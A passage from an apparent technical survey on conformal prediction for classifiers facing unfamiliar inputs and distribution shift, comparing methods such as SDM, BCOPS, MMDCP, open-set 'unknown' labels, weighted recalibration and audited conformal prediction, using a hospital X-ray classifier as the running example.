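Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, changes the softmax function itself. The replacement, called SDM, is

$$p_i(x) = \frac{(2+q)^{\,d\,z_i}}{\sum_k (2+q)^{\,d\,z_k}}$$

To find $q$, the system starts with the training example nearest the new input in feature space and counts how many in a row the network labelled correctly and with the same label it now predicts. To find $d$, it measures the distance from the new input to the nearest training example, then computes the share of held-out labelled examples that were farther from their own nearest training example. It does this for each class and uses the smallest share. Ordinary softmax is the special case with $q = e - 2$ and $d = 1$.

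If the input is farther away than any of the held-out examples, $d$ is zero and every label gets the same probability, whatever the logits. The logits (30, 15, 15, 15, 15), for which energy reweighting failed, then give each label 20%. If a tenth of the held-out examples are farther away and the nearest neighbour doesn't match, so that $d = 0.1$ and $q = 0$, the top label gets 41%. Because $d$ depends on distance in feature space, this method doesn't protect against unfamiliar images with familiar features.

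Schmaltz used SDM to decide which predictions to accept, not to build sets, but compared it with APS and RAPS. The system accepted a prediction under APS or RAPS if the set contained exactly one label at 95% coverage, and under SDM if the top probability was at least 95%. The task was to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, and the shifted data were social media posts. These results are for Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, with an extra trained layer added.

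| Rule for accepting | Reviews accepted | Accuracy | Posts accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-label APS set | 90% | 98% | 32% | 68% |
| One-label RAPS set | 89% | 98% | 32% | 68% |
| SDM probability of at least 95% | 81% | 99% | 2% | 99% |

Nearly a third of the one-label sets on posts were wrong. SDM avoided almost all such errors by rejecting 98% of the posts, but many of those rejections were unnecessary. The network trained with SDM would have labelled 88% of the posts correctly, compared with 59% for the one behind the APS and RAPS rows, so the table compares different classifiers as well as different rules. In another test, the SDM rule with a larger model accepted 27% of 245 true and false statements. Its accuracy on those was 93%, just short of the 95% target.

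An ordinary conformal score could also be computed from the SDM output, which would be flat for inputs far from the training data. Coverage on familiar inputs would hold if the calibration examples were not used to train the extra layer or to compute $d$. Like a nearest-neighbour detector, SDM needs the stored features of the training set for every new image, while energy reweighting needs only the logits.

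### A larger set or a rejection

Akhavan Attar and colleagues say the main practical advantage of their method is that it doesn't need a second model. This is a fair argument for choosing it over a separate detection network, but a weaker one for choosing it over a cutoff on free energy, which doesn't need a second model either.

With APS, reweighting and using a detector are nearly the same. Reweighted APS gives an image every label when $G(x) \le \hat{q}$, and a detector with that cutoff would flag exactly those images. But the hospital can choose a detector's false rejection rate directly, while under reweighting the share of proper X-rays that get every label depends on $\alpha$ and the calibration scores, and rises if the hospital asks for higher coverage. Neither option comes with a guarantee for unfamiliar images.

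Combining a detector with score reweighting helps only if the two rely on different signals. An image that passes a free energy cutoff has fairly large logits, so reweighting will usually change its set very little. If the detector measures feature distance instead, reweighting could still enlarge the set for an image with ordinary features but small logits.

A set of 87 labels out of 100 is useful only as a sign that something is wrong. It has too many labels to check, and for an image of no known class, the 13 missing labels are no less plausible than the rest. Long sets did help people label blurred photographs, but those sets usually contained the right answer.

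A large set can also have causes other than an unfamiliar input. Akhavan Attar and colleagues show that a network trained on classes of unequal size tends to give higher free energy to the rarer ones, so a large set may mean a rare disease instead of a stray image. With only four classes, a radiologist could also think a set containing all four came from an ordinary but difficult X-ray.

The software could replace any set above a chosen size with the message "not recognised", which would be much easier to act on than 87 labels. But this is abstention with set size as the detector score, so the hospital would have to measure how often proper X-rays trigger the message, as it would for any other screen.

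## Sets that can be empty or say "unknown"

An empty set shows more directly than a very long one that no label fits the input. But with softmax scores, an empty set can mean that the network's confidence was either very low or very high. Hechtlinger and colleagues remove this ambiguity by scoring each label with $p(x \mid y)$, how likely the class is to produce the input, instead of the softmax estimate of $p(y \mid x)$.

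### A separate test for each class

The method treats every class on its own:

1. Use part of the labelled examples of class $y$ to estimate the density $\hat p(x \mid y)$.
2. Compute this density for the remaining $n_y$ examples of the class, sort the values from lowest to highest, and take the one at position $\lfloor (n_y+1)\alpha \rfloor$ as the threshold $t_y$.
3. For a new input, return every class that finds it typical enough: $C(x) = \{y : \hat p(x \mid y) \ge t_y\}$.

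With 99 held-out pneumonia X-rays and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the fifth lowest density. A new pneumonia X-ray falls below it 5% of the time, by the usual ranking argument. The guarantee therefore holds within each class, and the user can choose a different $\alpha$ for each class.

The earlier blood test shows how this differs from using the label probability. Readings average 0 in healthy patients and 1 in sick ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the density estimates are exact and $\alpha = 0.05$, the prediction set includes each label whose group average is within 1.96 of the reading.

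| Reading | Probability of sickness | Set |
|---|---|---|
| -1.5 | 12% | {healthy} |
| 0.5 | 50% | {healthy, sick} |
| 2.5 | 88% | {sick} |
| 10 | 99.99% | empty |

The reading of 0.5 is ordinary for both classes, so its prediction set contains both labels. The reading of 10 is extremely unusual for either class, so its set is empty. A poor fit to one class doesn't raise the other's score, because the densities don't have to sum to one across classes.

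Angelopoulos and Bates describe conformal outlier detection as a test of whether a new point is exchangeable with the calibration data. An empty set means that the input failed this test for every class. If a familiar input gets an empty set, that set omits the true label, which happens for at most a share $\alpha$ of each class. Rejecting inputs with empty sets therefore has a known limit on its false rejection rate for both tuberculosis and normal X-rays, but not for subgroups within a class, such as children.

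An unfamiliar input gets a non-empty set if even one class accepts it, so having more classes makes empty sets less likely. If each class accepted a given kind of unfamiliar image 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 4% of those images would get a non-empty set with four classes, and nearly all would with 1,000. Acceptances aren't independent in practice, so the effect is smaller, but a classifier with many classes still needs stricter thresholds to return empty sets for unfamiliar inputs.

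### Early tests on photographs

Hechtlinger and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with the image network Xception. They removed its last layer, used the remaining network to describe each photograph by 2,048 features, and estimated a separate density for each of the 1,000 classes. Picking the class with the highest density gave the right label for 72.1% of the validation images, compared with 79% for the complete network. This was better than they expected, since density estimation is notoriously hard with so many features. They suggest that the estimates only have to rank inputs roughly correctly, because the thresholds depend only on the ranking.

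At 50% coverage, half of the prediction sets missed the true label, while the complete network's single best guess was right far more often. The sets contained 2.7 labels per image on average, and 25.2% of them were empty. Empty sets therefore made up about half of the misses, and the rest were sets of wrong labels.

Because the method scores each class without comparing it to the others, it also produces strange combinations. At $\alpha = 0.7$, a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog got the set {Shetland sheepdog, collie, toilet}. The photograph matched the sheepdog class very well, but that did not exclude the toilet class.

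For unfamiliar inputs, the tests were small and used different settings:

- All 100 images of random noise got empty sets at $\alpha = 0.01$. This was an easy test, because another network, Inception-v4, wasn't confident about them either. The class it favoured most, "kite", had an average probability of 8%.
- All 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock got empty sets at $\alpha = 0.5$. Inception-v4 gave seven of them a class probability above 0.5, with labels such as "ant" and "spider web".
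- A photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston got an empty set at $\alpha = 0.55$. ImageNet has no boxing class, and Inception-v4 chose "volleyball" with a probability of 0.38.

Empty sets are common at that level even for ordinary photographs, but if the Pollock paintings had behaved like those photographs, the chance of eleven empty sets would have been about one in four million. Still, few users would accept sets that omit the true label half the time, and the experiment doesn't show how many paintings would have got empty sets at 90% or 95% coverage.

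Hechtlinger and colleagues also tested familiar classes in a new form. Their network identified the gender of celebrities with 96.3% accuracy in one photograph collection, but only 57.7% in a second collection with more varied poses. On the first collection, nearly all the density-based sets that missed the true label were empty. On the second, many sets contained both labels at high coverage settings, and many were empty at low ones. Either result was more informative than a confident label that was wrong 42% of the time.

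Like other feature-based detectors, the density estimates can't recognise a stray image whose features match those of a known class.

### Learning from the incoming data

Ignoring the other classes also makes the sets larger than necessary. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, give an example with ten features, of which only the first differs between two classes. The other nine are noise, but they affect the density as much as the first. Even when the densities are known exactly, many points get both labels, although the first feature separates the classes well.

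Their alternative, BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets), also uses unlabelled inputs from the place where the classifier will work. They assume that these inputs are a mixture of the known classes, in possibly new proportions, and an unknown outlier class:

$$f_{\text{test}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tilde\pi_k f_k(x) + \varepsilon\, e(x)$$

Here $f_k$ is the density of class $k$, $e$ is the density of the outliers and $\varepsilon$ is their share. BCOPS scores class $k$ by how common the input is in that class relative to the incoming data:

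$$v_k(x) = \frac{f_k(x)}{f_k(x) + f_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

Suppose 5% of a hospital's incoming images are knee X-rays and the rest are split equally among the four chest classes. For an image that only pneumonia could produce, $f_{\text{test}}$ is 0.2375 times the pneumonia density, so pneumonia scores 0.81. If tuberculosis is equally likely to produce the image, both classes score 0.68. For a knee X-ray, every class scores close to zero, because knees occur in the incoming data but not in any of the classes.

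BCOPS never estimates the densities themselves. It obtains the scores from ordinary classifiers:

1. Divide the labelled examples and the incoming inputs into two halves each.
2. For each class $k$, train a classifier on the first halves to tell examples of class $k$ from incoming inputs. Its output estimates $v_k$.
3. Compare each incoming input in the second half with the class-$k$ examples in the second half. Leave class $k$ out of the set if the input ranks among the lowest share $\alpha$.
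4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The classifier can rely mainly on the features that matter, so the nine noisy ones have little effect. Coverage is again at least $1-\alpha$ within each class, however badly the classifier performs, because the examples used for ranking were not used to train it. The guarantee requires each class to look the same in the labelled and the incoming data. If a new scanner changes the appearance of every pneumonia X-ray, BCOPS may treat them all as outliers.

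Guan and Tibshirani simulated two classes that differed in the first feature and outliers that differed in the second. Outliers made up a third of the incoming data. All three methods in the table had 94–97% coverage for both classes.

| Basis of the sets | Outliers with an empty set | Familiar points with only the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| $p(y \mid x)$ | 20% | 94% |
| $p(x \mid y)$ | 46% | 57% |
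| BCOPS | 84% | 95% |

The ranking was different on handwritten digits, where the methods were trained on the digits 0 to 5 and tested on all ten. BCOPS again did best on the new digits, but sets based on $p(x \mid y)$ did worst, behind those based on $p(y \mid x)$. The features that separated the six known digits apparently also helped to recognise the other four, while the large number of pixels made the density estimates worse. Using $p(x \mid y)$ is sounder in principle for unfamiliar inputs, but a poor estimate of it can do worse than a good estimate of $p(y \mid x)$.

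The most practical test used about 360,000 network connection records from a 1999 contest. The classes were normal traffic and two kinds of attack, and other kinds of attack made up 3.5% of the incoming data. An ordinary random forest labelled more than half of these new attacks as normal. BCOPS gave 97.3% of the new attacks an empty set and still assigned the correct label to 99.94% of the familiar connections.

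### When incoming data are not enough

These good results depend on having seen many outliers. The classifier can learn from hundreds of knee X-rays that knees are outliers, but it can't learn much from one dog photograph. For a single dog, both $f_k$ and $f_{\text{test}}$ are tiny, and their estimated ratio depends on how the classifier extrapolates. Guan and Tibshirani leave the case of a single new observation to future work.

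Unlabelled data can also help a hospital estimate its detection rate, which it rarely knows, whatever screen it uses. Suppose BCOPS returns 85 empty sets for 1,000 incoming images, and the hospital estimates that 950 belong to known classes. If 5% of familiar images get empty sets, they account for 47.5 of the 85. The other 37.5 must come from the 50 outliers, so the estimated detection rate is 75%.

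Guan and Tibshirani estimate the 950 by looking at regions where a known class is common and assuming that outliers never occur there. Their estimates matched the true rates reasonably well on the digits. But an unlisted disease that looks like pneumonia would violate the assumption. The method would count some X-rays of that disease as pneumonia, so the detection rate would look better than it is.

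Wrong labels in the training data are another weakness. In *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025) replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones in two simulations and on the handwritten digits. Coverage stayed stable in the two-class simulation until about 40% of the labels were noisy, and it almost never fell below the 95% target in the other two tests. But the share of outliers with empty sets dropped considerably within the first 10% of noise in all three tests, then recovered at higher levels.

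A likely reason is that mislabelled examples loosen a class's threshold, much as stray images in the calibration data loosen a screen. A hospital that monitored only coverage wouldn't notice this.

### A simpler distance score

Lin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *MMDCP*, avoid both density estimation and the need to train classifiers. They measure how far an input lies from the centre of each class:

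$$s_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{(x_j - \mu_{kj})^2}{\sigma_{kj}^2}$$

where $\mu_{kj}$ and $\sigma_{kj}$ are the average and standard deviation of feature $j$ in class $k$. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance with the correlations between features left out, which makes it easy to compute when there are more features than examples. A conformal p-value for each class then determines whether the class enters the set. Lin and colleagues read an empty set as an outlier, one label as a clear case and several labels as an ambiguous one.

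Lin and colleagues use all the training examples both to estimate the averages and to rank the new input. This saves data but breaks exchangeability, because the training examples influenced the averages but the new input did not. The exact coverage guarantee applies only to an idealised version that knows the true averages and standard deviations. They prove that the practical version's p-values approach the ideal ones as the classes grow, so coverage holds in large samples.

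In a simulation with four classes, 1,000 features and 1,000 training examples per class, MMDCP detected all the outliers with 95.0% coverage. BCOPS detected 87.8% with random forests and none with logistic regression, probably because a linear boundary can't isolate a class that has other data on both sides. The outliers differed from the first class by their wider spread, which a distance score detects well.

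The two real datasets were small. On measurements of 199 wheat seeds of three varieties, MMDCP detected every outlier, while BCOPS gave every seed all three labels. On 600 artificial control charts, MMDCP again detected every outlier, and the better version of BCOPS detected 21%. Splitting the data puts BCOPS at a serious disadvantage on datasets this small. Half of the wheat training data is about 23 seeds per variety, so no p-value can be lower than about 4%, and only p-values close to that minimum lead to a rejection at the 5% level. These results favour MMDCP for small tables of measurements, but they don't show how it would do on images, where classes rarely form a single cluster around their average.

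### Adding a label for new classes

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* adds a "joker" label, called "unknown" here, that stands for every class not yet seen. A set can then express "pneumonia, or possibly something new", which an empty set can't.

The method addresses a gap in ordinary conformal prediction, whose sets can include only classes from the labelled data. Even when the data are exchangeable, a test input may belong to a new class. For example, a face recognition system's calibration and test photographs may come from the same crowd, yet some test photographs may show people who aren't in its files. If a third of them do, sets of known names can cover at most two-thirds of the test photographs, whatever coverage the user asks for.

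Biologists use the Good–Turing estimator, from 1953, to predict new species, and it can also estimate how common new classes are. Among $n+1$ exchangeable examples, the last has a new label exactly when its label occurs only once. Since the order is arbitrary, every example is equally likely to have such a label. The probability of a new label is therefore about $M_1/n$, where $M_1$ is the number of labels that occur exactly once in the $n$ known examples.

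The corresponding conformal p-value for the hypothesis that the next label is new is

$$\psi = \frac{M_1+1}{n+1}$$

If the label is new, $\psi$ equals the share of one-offs among all $n+1$ examples. Given that share, the last example is a one-off with that probability. The chance that the label is new and $\psi \le u$ is therefore at most $u$.

For 999 X-rays in which 19 diagnoses occur exactly once, $\psi$ is 0.02 for every new image. To distinguish between images, the method compares each one with the one-off cases:

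$$\psi(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{label } i \text{ occurs once and } \hat s(x_i) \ge \hat s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where $\hat s$ measures how closely an input resembles examples of classes seen at least twice. If the new X-ray resembles them more than all 19 one-off cases do, $\psi$ falls to 0.001. If it resembles them less than any of the 19, $\psi$ stays at 0.02.

The user divides the permitted error between the two tasks. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the user could allot 0.09 to the ordinary prediction set and 0.01 to the test for new labels. The method then adds "unknown" to the set unless $\psi(x) \le 0.01$, which here means that at most nine of the one-off cases resemble the common diagnoses as closely as the new X-ray does. The user can also set aside some of $\alpha$ for a test that allows "unknown" to stand alone. Overall coverage is at least 90%, counting "unknown" as correct for any class that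 the data don't contain.

The paper reports tests of the method on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with a coverage target of 80%. The columns show results with different numbers of labelled photographs.

| | 2,000 photographs | 6,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Test photographs of new people | 33% | 5% |
| Coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Known names per set | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Sets that include "unknown" | 77% | 18% |
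| New people whose set includes "unknown" | 92% | 55% |

The method met its target, and the lists of names were short enough to check. But "unknown" was often a false alarm. Going by the table, only about 39% of the sets that included it were for new people in the first case, and about 15% in the second.

These figures come from a version that picks the division of $\alpha$ by cross-validation and adjusts it for the estimated share of new labels. The exact guarantee applies only when the user fixes the division in advance. The paper supports the adjusted version with a large-sample argument and experiments.

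An alternative is to train a classifier with an "unknown" output and treat that output as an ordinary class. This also achieved 80% coverage. But the classifier trained on 90% of the labelled photographs, and its "unknown" had to stand for every person missing from those, including people who appeared only in the 10% kept for calibration. When all of those names are counted as part of the set, the two best versions had sets of about 30 names with 2,000 photographs and just under 7 with 6,000. However, with 6,000 photographs, one of them flagged more of the new people, 83% compared with 55%.

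### New classes and foreign inputs

The "unknown" label works because we can use existing data to estimate how often new classes will appear. If a hospital sees many rare lung diseases, some will occur just once in its archive, and the number of these indicates how often to expect a new one. The archive can't provide such an estimate for inputs that are foreign to the whole task, such as a dog photograph uploaded by mistake, because they aren't exchangeable with the archived data.

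The four-class X-ray classifier is an extreme case. It has hundreds of examples of each class, so no label occurs only once and $M_1$ is zero. With 999 calibration images, $\psi$ is 0.001 for every input, so "unknown" never appears at any sensible setting. The dog image gets a set of lung diagnoses, as it would without the method.

The same thing happens with unlisted diseases if engineers building a four-class dataset discard every X-ray with a different diagnosis. The remaining images are then no longer exchangeable with those of new patients, and the count of diagnoses that appear only once is misleadingly low. To use the method, the hospital would have to keep the rare cases with their own labels. It could also include stray X-rays of knees and hands as classes, if they arrived at a steady rate and someone labelled them.

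Density-based sets, by contrast, don't require evidence of how often out-of-distribution inputs arrive. They can reject a dog that nobody expected if its features look different from those in the training data, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Reading the three outputs

| Output | Most direct reading | Other common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set, from class densities, BCOPS or MMDCP | The input is unusual for every known class | An unusual example of a known class |
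| Large set, from the same methods | The input is typical of several classes | Poor scores, noisy labels or too few examples |
| Large set, from APS | The network spreads its probability over many labels | Either an ambiguous case or an unfamiliar input |
| Set with "unknown" | The data can't rule out a new class | A known class with few examples |

A radiologist can respond to a large set by choosing between its labels, but this makes sense only if one of them is likely to be right. An empty set should prompt the radiologist to check whether the file is a chest X-ray. If the set includes "unknown", the file probably is a chest X-ray, and the radiologist should next consider diagnoses outside the list.

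An unlisted disease that closely resembles pneumonia is the hardest case for all of these methods. The image's density under pneumonia is high enough to include that label, so the set is {pneumonia}. The feature-based test for new labels is also likely to leave out "unknown", because the image resembles a common class. Still, if the archive is exchangeable with new patients and the division of $\alpha$ is fixed at the values above, the test ensures that at most 1% of all inputs have a new label and a set without "unknown", however closely the new diseases resemble the known ones. If only 1% of patients have a new disease, the method could miss all of them and stay within that limit.

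## Recalibrating when the new inputs still have valid labels

When a hospital buys a new scanner or shares its classifier with another hospital, the new images look different but still show diseases such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. Because the correct labels are still among the classifier's classes, the hospital can try to restore coverage instead of abstaining on all the new images.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, show the problem on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue microscope images from five clinics. They trained networks to detect tumours in images from three of the clinics and calibrated APS on 1,000 images. Coverage met its target on other images from those clinics but fell short on images from the remaining two. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*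 (2026) reports that ordinary conformal sets for three vision-language models covered 94.5%, 89.2% and 81.2% of the images from a held-out hospital in the same collection. In the worst case, coverage was only 62.5% for one of the two classes.

Coverage can fall much further, and set size may not reveal the drop. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict kidney disease from patient records on a different patient population. Coverage fell to 22–25%, against a target of 90%. For two of the models, at least 99% of the sets still had exactly one label, and about three quarters of those labels were wrong.

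### Collecting new labels

The most direct remedy is to calibrate again on labelled images from the new site. Mehrtens and colleagues recalibrated with 1,000 images from the two new clinics, changing only the threshold and keeping the same network, and coverage returned to its target. The ranking argument applies again because the new calibration images and later images from the same clinics are exchangeable. If the network does poorly on the new images, the sets have to grow to reach the target.

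Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested how many labels recalibration takes, using images of nine tissue types and a 90% target. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave less than 85% coverage, which is close to the theoretical prediction. The threshold with 10 images is the highest score, so coverage falls below 85% only if all ten scores come from the lowest 85% of the score distribution. The probability of that is $0.85^{10}$, or 19.7%. The same reasoning gives about 11% for 50 images and 1.5% for 200. In the experiment, the shortfall had disappeared at 200 images.

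A few hundred labels may therefore be enough for one site, but every new site needs its own set. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital that can collect that many labels might do better to use them to improve the classifier.

### When the mix of diagnoses changes

Coverage can also fall when the images look the same but some diagnoses become more common. Suppose the sets cover 95% of normal X-rays and 75% of pneumonia X-rays. If three quarters of the X-rays are normal, overall coverage is 90%. At a hospital where only half are normal, it drops to 85%.

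Mehrtens and colleagues produced this effect by resampling Camelyon17 images from the original clinics to change the label frequencies. In a separate test on skin images, coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma. A clinic that sees a higher proportion of melanomas would therefore get lower coverage.

If the hospital knows the new label frequencies, perhaps from patient records, it can correct for them without new images. It weights each calibration score by the new frequency of its label divided by the old frequency. In the example, the weights are 0.67 for normal X-rays and 2 for pneumonia X-rays. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the conformal version of this correction to a 2021 paper by Podkopaev and Ramdas. The correction works only if pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals.

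### Reweighting by how common an input is

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, apply the same idea to inputs instead of labels. Each calibration input gets a weight that says how much more common such inputs are at the new site:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

For a new input $x$, the share of calibration example $i$ and the share of the new input itself are

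$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

The threshold is the lowest score such that calibration examples with scores at or below it make up at least $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. The total includes the new input's weight, which is assigned to an infinitely high score because the input's true label is unknown. If all the weights are equal, this gives the ordinary conformal threshold.

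Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration X-rays show adults and 100 show children, and the old threshold covers 92% of adults and 72% of children, or 90% overall. At a clinic where half the patients are children, coverage drops to 82%. Reweighting gives each adult X-ray a weight of 0.56 and each child's X-ray a weight of 5, so the two groups count equally, and the threshold rises until average coverage across the two groups is 90%.

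The price is precision, because a few heavily weighted examples now determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

which is 360 here instead of 1,000.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wings. They were predicting a number, so the method returned intervals instead of sets of labels. Coverage was 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% after they resampled the test data to create one. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

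To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which needs no labels from the new site. If $\hat p(x)$ is the estimated probability that an input $x$ is new, its weight is $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$, up to a constant that cancels.

### Where reweighting fails

The guarantee requires that any kind of input found at the new site could also have occurred at the old one. Suppose side-view X-rays meet this requirement but are rare at the old hospital, making up 1 in 10,000 images there and 1 in 10 at the new one, and none of the 1,000 calibration images is a side view. Each frontal image then has a weight of about 0.9, and a new side view has a weight of 1,000, which is 53% of the total. The calibration examples have only the other 47%, short of the 90% needed for a finite threshold, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label. This happens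 whenever the new input's share of the total weight exceeds $\alpha$.

Such a set is valid but useless, and no weighting can improve on it because the calibration data contain no scores from side views. If side views never occurred at the old hospital, the weight would be infinite and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

Estimated weights can hide this failure. One of the classifiers used by Tibshirani and colleagues sometimes gave an input a 100% probability of being new, so they capped the probability at 99%, which limits the weight to 99. With 1,000 calibration examples of average weight 1, a completely foreign input then gets at most 9% of the total weight. That is below $\alpha = 0.1$, so the threshold is finite again, at roughly the 99th percentile of the calibration scores, and the dog photograph could once more get the set {tuberculosis}.

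Reweighting can't help with an input that belongs to none of the known classes. An X-ray of an unlisted disease that looks like pneumonia doesn't even get a large set, because its weight is ordinary. The method also assumes that the relation between image and label stays the same, so a given image is equally likely to show pneumonia at either hospital. An unlisted disease breaks this assumption, and so can a scanner that makes healthy lungs look cloudy.

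Images pose a further difficulty, because the density ratio is hard to estimate when an input has thousands of pixels. If two hospitals stain their tissue differently, a classifier may tell their images apart almost perfectly, and then hardly any old image gets a useful weight. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, warn that errors in the estimated ratio carry over to coverage. They learn a threshold function directly and use a penalty that keeps a function $h$, a scaled version of that threshold, close to $w$. The penalty doesn't require an estimate of $w$, because

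$$E_{\text{old}}\big[(h(X)-w(X))^2\big] = E_{\text{old}}\big[h(X)^2\big] - 2\,E_{\text{new}}\big[h(X)\big] + \text{constant}$$

and unlabelled images from the two sites are enough to estimate both averages. Joshi and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on an image classification task, but their method still needs the old data to carry information about the new inputs.

Another option is to calibrate on the new images with the classifier's own predictions as labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, derive lower bounds on coverage for this approach when the appearance of each class changes by a limited amount. A confidently wrong prediction produces a low score, which can make the threshold too strict. They therefore replace some predictions with random labels where the classifier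 is uncertain, which reduces the loss of coverage but makes the sets larger. This does little when the classifier is confidently wrong.

### Auditing the old classifier

Even with new labels, recalibration restores only average coverage, so the sets can still miss nearly all the hard inputs. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use some of the new labels to find out where the old classifier fails:

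1. Split the labelled examples from the new site into two parts.
2. On the first part, record whether the old classifier's top label is correct, and train a second model, the audit model, to predict this. Its output $\hat r(x)$ estimates the probability that the top label is right.
3. With two classes, give the top label a probability of $\hat r(x)$ and the other label $1-\hat r(x)$.
4. Compute the nonconformity scores from these probabilities and calibrate them on the second part.

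The audit model can use the image, the softmax output, hidden features, OOD scores and the distance to the training data, so it has information that softmax discards. Average coverage at the new site is at least $1-\alpha$ even if the audit model is poor, because the model was not trained on the second part.

A stricter version keeps the original scores but sets thresholds by audit score, so that coverage also holds within groups such as "$\hat r(x)$ at most 0.7" and "$\hat r(x)$ above 0.7". For the groups one would get from the true reliability, the guarantee becomes weaker by

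$$(1+\alpha)\,\frac{P(\text{wrong group})}{P(\text{group})}$$

If 10% of the inputs are truly unreliable and the audit model puts 2% of all inputs in the wrong group, the guaranteed coverage for the unreliable inputs drops from 90% to 68%.

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on Camelyon17, using a mixture of images, 90% from the original hospital and 10% from another. The table shows results with 1,000 new labels and a 90% target. An image counts as unreliable if the old classifier was right on at most a third of the image's 50 nearest neighbours.

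| Method | Coverage, all images | Labels per set, all images | Coverage, unreliable images | Labels per set, unreliable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration only | 90.0% | 1.04 | 22.2% | 1.12 |
| Audit, average guarantee | 90.0% | 1.03 | 87.0% | 1.38 |
| Audit, group guarantee | 90.1% | 1.07 | 86.1% | 1.85 |
| Retrained classifier | 90.2% | 1.20 | 89.3% | 1.35 |

Recalibration alone produced mostly one-label sets for the unreliable images, and most of those sets were wrong. The simpler audit raised coverage from 22% to 87% without making the average set larger. This improvement is partly due to having only two classes. If the audit model predicts that "tumour" is probably wrong, then "normal" is probably right, so the audit can swap one label for the other.

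With more classes, the audit doesn't identify which of the other labels is right. On CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of which had severely altered contrast, the audit raised coverage on unreliable images from 45% to 86%, but the average set for those images grew from 3.5 labels to 8.3 out of ten. Sets that large are useful mainly as a warning, because they rule out fewer than two of the ten labels on average. The average set for all images also grew, from 1.9 labels to 3.7.

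The audit also needs enough labels. With 200 labels instead of 1,000 on Camelyon17, it covered only 64% of the unreliable images, while retraining covered 86% but produced larger sets on average.

### Preparing for a hospital that has sent no data

If a group of hospitals pools its labelled data to set one threshold, that threshold may not work for the next hospital to join, because high coverage at one hospital can offset low coverage at another in the pooled average.

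*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests separate calibration for patients with and without a particular measurement, using intensive-care records from 82 hospitals. In the pooled data, this brought coverage in the worse group closer to its target for all three prediction models. Within individual hospitals, the improvement shrank for all three and became a loss for one. The paper also notes that separate calibration can't correct a group's errors if those errors change at a new hospital.

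Zou and Liu (2024), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*, choose a threshold for the worst case instead. They assume that the new hospital's data lie within a distance $\rho$ of some mixture of the known hospitals' data. One of the distances they consider is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the score distributions are known exactly, the method works as follows:

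1. For each known hospital, find the share of true-label scores at or below every possible threshold.
2. At each threshold, keep the lowest of these shares.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which this share reaches $1-\alpha+\rho$.

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the threshold has to cover 95% of the cases at every known hospital. Coverage is then still 90% even if up to 5% of the new cases differ in the worst possible way. If $\rho$ is 0.1 or more, the threshold has to cover 100% of known cases, which usually makes the sets very large.

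Because the data are finite, the method needs a further margin. For five hospitals with 10,000 examples each, the formula raises the 95% requirement to about 97%. With 1,000 examples each, the requirement exceeds 100% for any choice of margin, so the method can't give a useful threshold.

The greater obstacle is $\rho$, which nobody can measure for a hospital that has sent no data. Zou and Liu tested the method only on simulated regression data because they did not know how to set $\rho$ for real datasets. They point out that other theories of robustness also assume a limit on the shift without saying how to find it. That is fair for a theorem, but a hospital has to choose a value to use the method. To help choose one, it could leave out one known hospital at a time and measure how far coverage falls, although the next hospital may differ more than any of these. Zou and Liu also note that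 no method can guarantee coverage for an arbitrary new distribution unless it always returns every label.

### Choosing between recalibration and abstention

The choice depends on whether the inputs have a right label among the classifier's classes, and whether someone can supply labelled examples of them.

| Right label among the classes? | Data from the new source | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Labelled examples | Recalibrate, and audit or retrain if errors cluster |
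| Yes | Unlabelled examples only | Reweight if the old data include similar inputs, otherwise abstain until labels arrive |
| Yes | None | Use a cautious threshold if a limit on the shift is credible, otherwise abstain |
| No | Any | Abstain, or add the class and retrain |

A detector may flag both a child's chest X-ray and a knee X-ray, so a radiologist needs to review the flagged images to determine which have valid labels. If many of them are children's chest X-rays, the hospital can label a few hundred and use them to calibrate a separate threshold for children. Once coverage on a fresh sample meets the target, the screen can let these images through.

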